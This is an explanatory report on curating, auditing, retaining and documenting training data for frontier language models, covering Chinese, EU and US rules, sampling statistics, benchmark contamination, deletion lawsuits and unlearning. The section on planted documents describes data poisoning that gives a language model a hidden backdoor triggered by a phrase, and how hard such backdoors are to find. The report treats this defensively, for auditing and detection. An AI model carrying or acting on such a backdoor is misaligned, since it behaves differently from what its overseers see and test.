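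The binding rules here are China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. TC260 told providers to follow its document in that assessment and submit the report. The provider marks every requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A provider that has not met a requirement can still file, but must explain why and either prove that another measure works as well or describe how it plans to comply. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report.

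Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes how filing worked in practice, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Companies gave the authorities test accounts, and the authorities could ask for several rounds of changes before a model's public release. A company couldn't formally fail, but it could be stuck in the process for a long time. In this account, officials or their contractors tested the model directly, while the company documented its own internal tests. The 96% figure may therefore depend heavily on the developer's honesty.

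By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That shows the process is in regular use, but not how often a corpus fell short, because the government publishes only successful filings. In a note to its translation of the service standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in a competitive and fast-moving industry.

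### Europe, the United States and ISO

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its intended purpose, but it sets no percentages for these criteria. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of that software is responsible for meeting the criteria, not the developer of a general-purpose model that the software uses.

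The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safeguard. A company that signs the chapter must reduce serious risks to an acceptable level but may choose other methods. Anthropic's decision to rely on classifiers instead of pretraining filters for chemical and biological weapons is compatible with the chapter.

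ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, defines ways to measure properties such as accuracy and completeness, but each organisation decides what result is good enough. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests assessing training data for problems that include obscenity, privacy violations and CBRN information, but sets no limits for them.

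The EU and the United States therefore set no numerical quality minimum for a frontier developer's corpus, such as a share of a sample that must pass, although some material is illegal to possess in any amount. Developers that want a minimum have to write one into their own policies, and the Chinese check is a useful model if they replace its definition of illegal content.

### What a sample of 4,000 can measure

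Suppose reviewers read 4,000 random documents and 160 fail, so exactly 96% pass. The usual formula gives the margin of error, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 4,000) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

The true pass rate is probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus because a random sample of 4,000 documents gives almost the same precision for a corpus of a billion documents as for one of a million. The table shows how likely a corpus is to pass at different true failure rates, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

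| True share of failing documents | Expected failures in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

Checking 4,000 sampled documents distinguishes well between a corpus in which 3% of documents fail and one in which 5% do. But in a corpus of a billion documents, a 4% failure rate means 40 million failing documents. Even if none of the sampled documents fails, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.075%, which could still mean about 750,000 failing documents in the corpus.

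Reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a third of the failing documents, a corpus with a 6% failure rate will appear to have a 4% rate. A developer can estimate this error by having a second person read some of the same documents without seeing the first person's decisions.

A more basic weakness of the software check is that the service standard recommends keywords and classifiers both for filtering the data and for testing the filtered data. If a developer uses the same classifier for both, nearly everything will pass, because the classifier has already removed whatever it can detect. Checking 10% of the corpus this way mostly tests whether the filter ran, so the human sample is a better test of whether the filter works.

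A sample of the whole corpus also provides little information about small sources. A website that supplies 0.1% of the documents will have about four in the sample, so the developer needs to check that site separately. The Chinese documents set no minimum sample size for checks on individual sources. If a developer reads 100 pages from a site where 8% of the pages are illegal, there is about an 18% chance that it will find five or fewer illegal pages and accept the site.

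The sample should match the proportions of data the model will see in training. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best web pages and dropped the worst, so a sample of their stored pages would not have matched the training run. A sample that counts every document equally is as likely to include a given two-line forum post as a given book, although the book has far more influence on training. A policy can therefore require a second sample in which longer documents are more likely to be selected.

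### Planted documents

Suppose someone has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion. The expected number in a sample of 4,000 is:

250 × 4,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

An auditor would have to repeat the whole check a thousand times, on average, to find one planted document. Reviewers would need to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing even one. The 10% software sample would contain about 25, but the software looks for the listed risks and might not recognise a planted document. Even if it flagged all 25, the pass rate of a sample of 100 million would not visibly change.

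Such small numbers matter because of poisoning, in which an attacker publishes text hoping that a developer will train on it. The text can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier research generally assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus. If so, larger corpora would be harder to poison, since an attacker who needed 0.1% of a billion documents would have to plant a million.

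Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size. They worked about as well in the largest training set as in the smallest, despite being a much smaller share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

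The result is less certain for frontier models. The largest of these training sets was under 3% of the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. The backdoor in the main experiments made the model produce gibberish, which is probably easier to teach than a complex behaviour such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get pages past a developer's filters and might need to publish many more than 250 for enough to get through.

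Even so, Souly and colleagues give developers good reason not to rely on a percentage limit to prevent poisoning. If an attacker needs about the same number of documents regardless of corpus size, a fixed percentage limit offers less protection as the corpus grows, because those documents make up a smaller share of it.

The Chinese standards treat the problem inconsistently. The data standard recommends looking for poisoned data and describes two kinds: large amounts of wrong or irrelevant data meant to make the model generally worse, and data with special features meant to cause particular errors. But a developer can skip this check and still conform. The service standard requires the finished model to be inspected regularly for backdoors and the results to be recorded. An inspector who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may not find the backdoor, because the model can behave normally when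 the trigger is absent.

Checks on the data should therefore look for patterns across documents. Deduplication will remove most of the planted pages if they are near copies of each other. If the attacker writes each page differently, the developer can search for unusual phrases that recur on unrelated sites. The developer can also limit how many documents it takes from any site that did not appear in earlier crawls, which would force an attacker to control more sites. None of these checks is reliable against a careful attacker, and the phrase search will also flag many harmless slogans and song lyrics.

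### Leaked test questions

Test questions that leak into a corpus are also too rare for a random sample to find, but the developer knows what they look like and can search every document for them. Without that search, it can't trust the scores it uses to choose filters and judge the finished model. Suppose a model would get 60% on a test of 1,000 questions, but 50 of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 62%. That 2-point increase is close to the 2.3 points that DCLM-Baseline's developers gained by halving the share of pages they kept.

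Quality filters can make test contamination worse. A classifier that favours educational pages will tend to keep pages of exam questions, including leaked test questions. The developer may then credit the filter with finding better text when the model scored higher because its training data contained more of the answers. A developer running a filtering trial therefore needs to search both versions of the corpus for test questions in the same way before training.

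Developers can look for leaks in the corpus or in the model's behaviour:

| Check | What the developer does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Flags any document that shares a long run of words, such as 13, with a test question | Paraphrases, translations and questions with changed numbers |
| Similarity search | Uses a model to find documents close in meaning to a question | Short questions inside long documents |
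| Marker search | Removes documents with a unique string that the test's authors put in their files | Questions that someone copied without the string |
| Completion test | Gives the model half a question and checks whether it supplies the rest word for word | Answers the model learned without memorising the question |
| New questions | Compares scores on the published test with scores on unpublished questions of similar difficulty | Leaks too small to change the score noticeably |

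Word matching is easy to defeat, even by accident. If a website changes one word in every ten, no run of 13 words will match the original, though a student would recognise the question immediately. Searching for shorter runs catches more altered copies but also flags common phrases and famous quotations. The search also has to cover answers, because a forum post that gives the solution to "question 14" without repeating the question will not match the question's text.

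Similarity search catches many paraphrases but has trouble telling a leaked question from an ordinary lesson on the same subject. If a test asks why ice floats, a model should still learn from a page that explains why. A policy can exclude only text evidently adapted from the test, and have people review a sample of the doubtful cases. The policy also needs a rule for synthetic data, because a model asked to write practice problems may reproduce test questions it has memorised.

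The last two checks in the table don't require access to the corpus, so outsiders can use them. But a lower score on new questions is weak evidence of a leak if those questions are harder than the old ones. The test's developers can compare their difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before the original test appeared.

Leaks can also distort measurements of how well safety filters work. If an unfiltered corpus contains questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, a model trained on it will score higher than its knowledge justifies. A weapons filter will probably remove the pages containing those questions, since they resemble the material it targets, and the drop in score will overstate how much knowledge the filter removed. The developer can avoid this by removing the known WMDP questions from both the filtered and unfiltered corpora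 before training a model on each.

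## Deciding what to keep, for how long, and what to delete

A developer can search a corpus for leaked test questions only while it still has the corpus. It also needs the data, or good records of it, to give a court evidence or tell a regulator where a passage came from. But stored data can be stolen, misused or demanded in a lawsuit, and licences often limit how long the developer may keep it. The GDPR requires a company to delete or anonymise personal data once the company no longer needs it for a stated purpose, but doesn't set a fixed number of days.

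### A retention table

A retention table lists why each kind of material is kept and until when. The rules below are suggestions, not legal requirements, and regulatory paperwork has its own retention periods.

| Material | Reasons to keep it | Reasons to delete it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawls | Rerunning a better extractor or filter | Unfiltered personal data, later opt-outs | Delete a year after the last training run that used them |
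| Cleaned corpus | Repeating a run, investigating a disputed text | Theft, expired licences, erasure requests | Keep while any model trained on it is in use |
| Removed material | Measuring the filter's mistakes | It contains the worst of the corpus | Delete within 30 days, except for a sample |
| User conversations | Training, detecting misuse | Privacy | Follow the promise made to the user |
| Filter code, thresholds and logs | Explaining a failure years later | Few, except for weapons classifiers | Keep permanently |
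| Provenance records | Tracing a text to its source and to the models trained on it | They may name individuals | Keep until nobody can still sue over the models |
| Old models | Investigating an incident | Theft, memorised personal data | Keep one offline copy of each released model |

Code and thresholds take up almost no space and can partly replace the bulky items. A developer that used a public archive can record the release number and regenerate its cleaned corpus later, although the archive may have removed some pages by then. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

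The rule for removed material can settle the dispute between the account holders and the auditor over deleted bank statements. Here it is applied to a collection the size of the one that Olmo 3's developers removed from their academic PDFs:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | 7.6 million PDFs that the personal-data filter removed |
| Purpose | Measuring how many of them the filter should have kept |
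| What stays | A random sample of 1,000, plus the number removed at each score |
| Access | Two reviewers and the auditor, on a computer with no internet connection |
| Deletion | Everything else after 30 days, and the sample after the audit or after a year, whichever comes first |
| Proof | The deletion software logs a count, and someone outside the data team checks it |
| Exception | The company's lawyers can suspend deletion in writing |

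Suppose reviewers check a sample of 1,000 files that a filter removed, about one in every 7,600. If they find that 900 deserved removal, the filter's precision is probably between 88% and 92%. To measure recall, they need a second sample from the files still in the corpus, because those include the ones the filter missed. Waiting 30 days before deleting the removed files gives the team time to notice a broken filter and restore the files.

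### Removed weapons material

A filter for weapons material gathers in one place the documents the developer considers most dangerous. In the earlier example of a billion documents, hazardous ones were about 95 times as common in the removed material as in the whole corpus, and a more precise filter would leave an even more dangerous collection. Someone who stole the collection and the classifier's scores could use the scores to find the most dangerous documents first.

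The developer can destroy the collection, keep only hashes of it, or store it under restricted access.

If the developer destroys the text that its filter removed, thieves can't steal it from the developer, but the developer can no longer check the filter's mistakes or recover harmless virology papers. Destroying the text also rules out the active suppression that Glarou and Jaggi tested and the second version of the model that O'Brien would train for registered biologists, since both need that text.

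Hashes let the developer exclude the same documents from later crawls and confirm that it removed a particular document if someone produces a copy, but they don't match altered copies. Anyone who steals an ordinary hash list can also hash documents found online and learn which ones the developer judged hazardous. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the list. The list should not include web addresses, because they would make it a directory of weapons material, much like the list of illegal links that LAION could not publish.

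Restricting access to the data preserves every possible use of it, but the data remains a target for theft. A reasonable version would be to keep an encrypted copy on a computer with no network connection and require two people to unlock it together.

No frontier developer appears to have published what it does with this material. For a developer with no plan to use the text, the best choice is probably to destroy nearly all of it, keep keyed hashes, and let cleared experts review a small sample before destroying that too. However, destroying the text achieves little if hundreds of engineers can still use the classifier to rebuild the collection.

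A company should keep no child abuse images for its own purposes, but a US online service that reports such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children must preserve the contents of its report for a year.

### User conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic extended the retention period for some conversations with Claude from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the longer period applies to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who let the company train on their chats and coding sessions. For those who decline, the period remains 30 days. Anthropic also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years. The change does not affect business, government and education customers, or developers who use Claude through its API.

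Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they could not keep using Claude until they did. Anthropic describes this as a choice to allow training, while heise online's *Opt-out required* describes it as a new use of data that people have to opt out of.

The company says the longer period supports model development and helps it detect misuse better. Thirty days is short for training data, since a developer may need months to clean and label a dataset and schedule a run. But if someone uses Claude at a steady rate, keeping five years of their conversations means storing about 60 times as much text as keeping 30 days, all of which a thief could steal or a court could request.

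Users can delete a conversation at any time, and Anthropic will then not use it for future training. This does not apply to models already trained on the conversation.

OpenAI normally keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. This period is not comparable to the other company's 30 days, because it starts only when the user deletes the conversation. OpenAI deletes text sent through its API from its logs after 30 days, and it never stores the text of business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement.

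### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Promises to delete usually have an exception for legal duties. In the United States, a company that is being sued, or reasonably expects to be, must stop deleting material that may be evidence. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction that overrides the retention table.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training on its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, so that the newspaper could look for copies of its work. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API use, including conversations users had already asked OpenAI to delete. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the demand conflicts with the company's promises to its users. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small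 legal and security team could open. It also appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June.

Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that a new order on 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve ChatGPT data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that OpenAI must also keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides agreed on. OpenAI says the remaining store holds user data from April to September 2025.

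The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. According to The Decoder (2025), the Times asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later resisted handing over even those, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI would comply while it appealed, and that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. They all predate the preservation order, so they must have come mainly from chats that OpenAI was already keeping under its ordinary retention period.

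In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. They alleged that the company had destroyed millions of chat histories and had hidden for two years that it could search its training data for their articles (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*). Crane-Newman writes for the New York Daily News, one of the newspapers suing. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August it told the court that it had violated no preservation order and had not misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

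Whoever is right, developers can prepare for such a dispute. The policy should name the person who can suspend deletion. The software should be able to suspend it for only one product, region or period, which requires recording each conversation's product, region and date. Staff should also keep a list of the company's search tools, so that its lawyers don't tell a judge that a search is impossible when another team already runs such searches regularly.

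### Destroying pirated books

By contrast, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case over pirated books, requires Anthropic to destroy every file it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and every copy that originated from those files. Anthropic must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify it in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep the books it scanned.

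The clause does not cover Books3, the third pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded. It also does not override any legal duty to preserve evidence, which may matter more. The court approved the settlement and entered judgment on 20 July 2026, so the deadline for destroying the files would normally have been 19 August. But about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued separately, according to Writer Beware, and music publishers are also suing the company for $3 billion, according to Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. The pirated files could be evidence in some of these cases, and Anthropic would then have to keep them. The agreement does not require Anthropic to publish the certificate, so the public may not learn when the files are gone.

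In Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, gives a practical reason to destroy files: once they no longer exist, they can't end up in a training run by mistake. This was a real risk at Anthropic, where hundreds of engineers had access to the pirated library. The law professor Edward Lee warns in the same article against destroying training data too quickly, since authors would then find it harder to prove that a developer had used their work. A good provenance record meets part of this objection, because a list of titles, sources and training runs would show that a book had been used even after the book was deleted.

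Anthropic benefited from being able to make such a statement, which a developer without records could not have done. Some authors wanted the court to order the company to delete its models as well. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) held that this went beyond the settlement, and cited Anthropic's representation that no part of the two collections was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially.

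### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the 2019 case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data. In January 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app, 90 days to delete the models it had developed with unlawfully collected user data. Later cases involved a diet app for children and Amazon's Ring cameras. According to Andrews, the Ring order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

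None of these cases involved a large language model. If one did, the phrase "in whole or in part" could mean that a company has to delete an expensive model, and any model trained on its output, because of one unlawful dataset among hundreds. The lawyer Eran Kahana told Andrews that a company that can't extract the data might have to destroy the whole model. Provenance records can limit the damage by showing which models never used the dataset.

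The FTC now seems less eager to order the deletion of data and algorithms. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed this remedy as one of "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open. Orders to delete data have continued. *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a June order against a company whose breach exposed the records of 10.1 million students. The company must delete data it doesn't need and limit how long it keeps the rest, so a developer that keeps unneeded data can get into trouble even if it collected everything lawfully.

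*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that regulators other than the FTC, as well as private litigants, have begun to ask for model deletion, and that the remedy's scope has widened since the first cases. US copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. If an American court agreed with the Munich court that memorised lyrics are copies inside a model, a songwriter could argue that the model itself should be destroyed.

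### Why deleting a document does not change the model

Deleting a web page from storage does not change a model already trained on it. Each training step adjusts most of the model's weights slightly, starting from the result of the previous step, so after hundreds of thousands of steps nobody can find and subtract the part that came from one page.

The only sure way to remove a document's influence from a model is to train a new model without it. The developer has to remove every copy from the training data, including quotations on other sites, and pay for a full training run. No developer will do this for one person. A developer can collect requests and leave all the documents out of its next model, but the old model still contains what it learned from them and stays in use until the developer withdraws it. Downloaded copies of an open model can stay in use indefinitely.

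Output blocking is much cheaper. The developer checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that contain a forbidden name or passage. In late 2024 ChatGPT would break off when it was about to write the name David Mayer, which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. Blocking one person's name also blocks it for everyone who shares it, and it misses descriptions such as "the only dentist in Little Marsh". Output blocking doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't work against someone who has a copy of them.

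Developers use unlearning to try to remove the effect of particular text from a model's weights without retraining the model from scratch. In a typical method, the developer trains the model to be worse at predicting the text it should forget, while continuing to train it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. Afterwards the model usually fails questions about the text it was trained to forget, but it is much harder to tell whether it has lost the information or only stopped producing it.

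Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned, then asked about a second group of unlearned facts that could not be worked out from the first. The fine-tuning should not have helped if the information was gone, but the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second group, so most of the facts were still in the weights.

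*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes less memory. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to protect their general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, but 83% after quantization to four bits per weight. The researchers attribute this to the methods changing the weights so little that rounding often returns them to their old values. Circuit breaking was similarly fragile in *Deep Ignorance*.

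These results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune or compress. Unlearning may stop a closed model from repeating a passage to ordinary users. But passing a test of direct questions is poor evidence that the information is gone, and a developer should not rely on it to tell a regulator that someone's data has been erased.

### What a person who asks for erasure can expect

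Suppose a Prague resident named Jana Novak finds that a chatbot mentions her 2009 bankruptcy because its training data included a local newspaper's report of it. She asks the developer to erase the information.

Under the GDPR, the developer must normally reply to a deletion request within a month, though it can take two more if the request is complex. It may ask for details to tell the person apart from others with the same name. It may also refuse on certain grounds, such as freedom of expression or the need to keep evidence for a lawsuit. It has a weaker reason to refuse when the request concerns a private individual's old debts than when it concerns a finance minister's.

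Her own conversations with the chatbot are the easiest data to remove. She can delete them herself, and they should be gone from the company's systems within the stated period unless a legal hold applies.

She can expect the developer to search its stored corpora for the newspaper article and remove the copies it finds. If the developer keeps several cleaned versions, it has to search each one. It should also keep a record of what to exclude so that the next crawl doesn't collect the article again. A keyed hash of the article is better for this than a list with her name on it, but the hash won't catch a rewritten version.

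The most she is likely to get soon for the current model is a block on certain answers, though the developer may train the next model without the article. A chatbot that can search the web may still find the original, so she should also write to the newspaper and to the search engines. If the developer refuses or does too little, she can complain to the data protection authority, which has stronger powers and can, in serious cases, order the developer to erase a model.

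Her rights would be weaker in the United States, where they vary by state. California residents can require a company to delete personal information it collected from them, but the law excludes publicly available information. It would probably not cover an article that a crawler took from a newspaper's website.

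## What must be documented and what must be published

A developer can find the newspaper report about Jana Novak's bankruptcy only if it recorded where the article came from and which models trained on it. Such records are mainly for the developer's own staff. EU law also requires a technical description that regulators can request, and both the EU and California require a public statement. Regulators can get much more detail than the public, though less than the developer's engineers need.

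### Internal records

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that list an electronic component's properties and limits. A dataset's datasheet covers why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. This works well for a dataset published once, but a frontier corpus changes with every training run as the developer adjusts filtering thresholds, drops sources and repeats documents. A written description therefore soon goes out of date.

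Later formats are easier for software to use. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a form that programs can read. In the same year, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standard fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. With records like these, a developer can search in seconds for every dataset from one supplier.

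Neither format replaces a record of the developer's decisions. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a dataset contains does little for accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. Staff who inherit a filter have the same problem, because they can't tell from a threshold of 0.7 what happened at 0.6. The record should therefore include the reason for each decision.

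Suppose the developer has bought the staff articles of the *Harbour Gazette*, the invented newspaper used earlier to show how to vet a source. A good provenance record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | *Harbour Gazette*, staff articles only, 1961–2026 |
| Permission | Contract covering every training stage, later models and synthetic rewriting, but not live retrieval |
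| Delivery | 1,843,000 articles, received on 20 March 2026, with a hash and the original web address of each |
| Removed | 52,000 by version 4 of the personal-data filter, 9,000 as near copies |
| Threshold | 0.7, because the filter also removed many sports reports at 0.6 |
| Measured errors | Precision 91%, recall 84%, from a check of 1,000 removed and 5,000 kept articles |
| Use | Two passes in pretraining, none in later stages, with the name of each model |
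| Approval | The head of data and a company lawyer, with dates |
| Duties | Delete the stored files when the licence ends, and remove any agency articles the *Gazette* reports |

If the bankruptcy report had come from the *Gazette*, staff could look up its address, find the hash, and see which versions of the corpus and which models included it. They couldn't do this with only a record for the archive as a whole. The filtering software should record the counts and version numbers automatically. If someone fills them in from the written policy months later, the record will describe what the developer meant to do and leave out any jobs that failed.

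### What regulators can request

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, or to national authorities. Annex XI to the Act lists the contents. For training data, they include:

- the type and provenance of the data;
- curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering;
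- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- how the provider obtained and selected the data;
- measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

A filter for weapons material is a curation method, so a regulator can learn about it even if the public cannot. But Annex XI does not mention thresholds, error rates or counts of removed documents. It also does not require a separate entry for every source, so a provider could describe the *Gazette* and fifty other newspapers in one paragraph. A regulator who wants more detail has to ask. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can also test models, demand corrections and issue fines.

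Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which also covers the data's type, provenance and curation methods.

Article 53 does not set a period for keeping the documentation. A separate article requires the EU representative of a non-EU provider to keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic each name an Irish company as the provider and have no such representative. But both have signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, which commits them to keep old versions of their documentation, though not the training data itself, for ten years.

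Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary.

### The EU's public summary

The public summary must be "sufficiently detailed", and providers must use the template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission wanted the summary to help copyright holders and people whose data is in the corpus exercise their rights, and expected it to be useful to researchers and to companies that build on the model. The summary covers data used at every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not web pages that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

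The template's opening part covers the provider, the model, the languages and the latest date of collection. Providers also give the amount of each type of data, as one of three brackets. For text, the middle bracket runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting such ranges instead of exact figures.

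The next part covers sources, and the detail required depends heavily on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
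| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names, purpose, behaviour, dates, types of site and the most-scraped domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on any, from which services, and of what type |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their contracts. In the summary, the whole record for the *Gazette* is reduced to ticks beside "Yes" and "Text".

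A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of its type after filtering, so the threshold rises with the size of the corpus. Books3, the collection of 196,640 pirated books, would be roughly 26 billion tokens at 130,000 tokens a book. A provider with more than about 850 billion tokens of public text could use all of Books3 without having to name it.

A provider that crawls the web itself must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule. It could mean a tenth of all the domains. If a crawler took text from 20 million domains, the list would then have 2 million names, in a file of about 30 megabytes. The rule could also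 mean the largest domains that together supply a tenth of the content, which might be a few dozen names. The Commission's later FAQ supports the longer list, since it refers to the top 10% of all domains scraped.

The Commission's wording gives providers room to publish less. The template requires a list, but the explanatory notice describes a summary of the list "in a summarised narrative form". The rule also excludes Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A newspaper whose articles reached the developer only through Common Crawl would therefore not be on the list, however many the developer used. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

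In the last part of the template, which covers data processing, providers describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. Most technical knowledge about weapons is legal, so a provider can complete every compulsory field without mentioning a weapons filter. The only place to describe one is an optional box at the end.

### Dates, fines and the first requests

The duty to document and publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a provider can't reconstruct part of an older model's data history, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gap. When a provider trains a released model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. OpenAI's statement that its figures for GPT-6 Astra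 cover all later releases would not excuse it from making these updates.

The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

The approach of that date seems to have prompted providers to publish. In March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries in the required form. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries across all providers in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that, in AIAL's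 preliminary judgement, need one. Those 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna might cover Sol if one model is based on the other.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law and supply the missing summaries. A company that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined under the same limits.

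Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies to its first requests in October, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. These requests concerned missing summaries, so a provider that has published a vague summary doesn't yet know whether the Commission will accept it.

Copyright holders have no special channel for complaining about a poor summary. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel, and insiders have a whistleblower tool. The Commission may strengthen the rules. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation, open until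 3 November, on options that include compulsory disclosure of crawlers, record keeping, and a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise.

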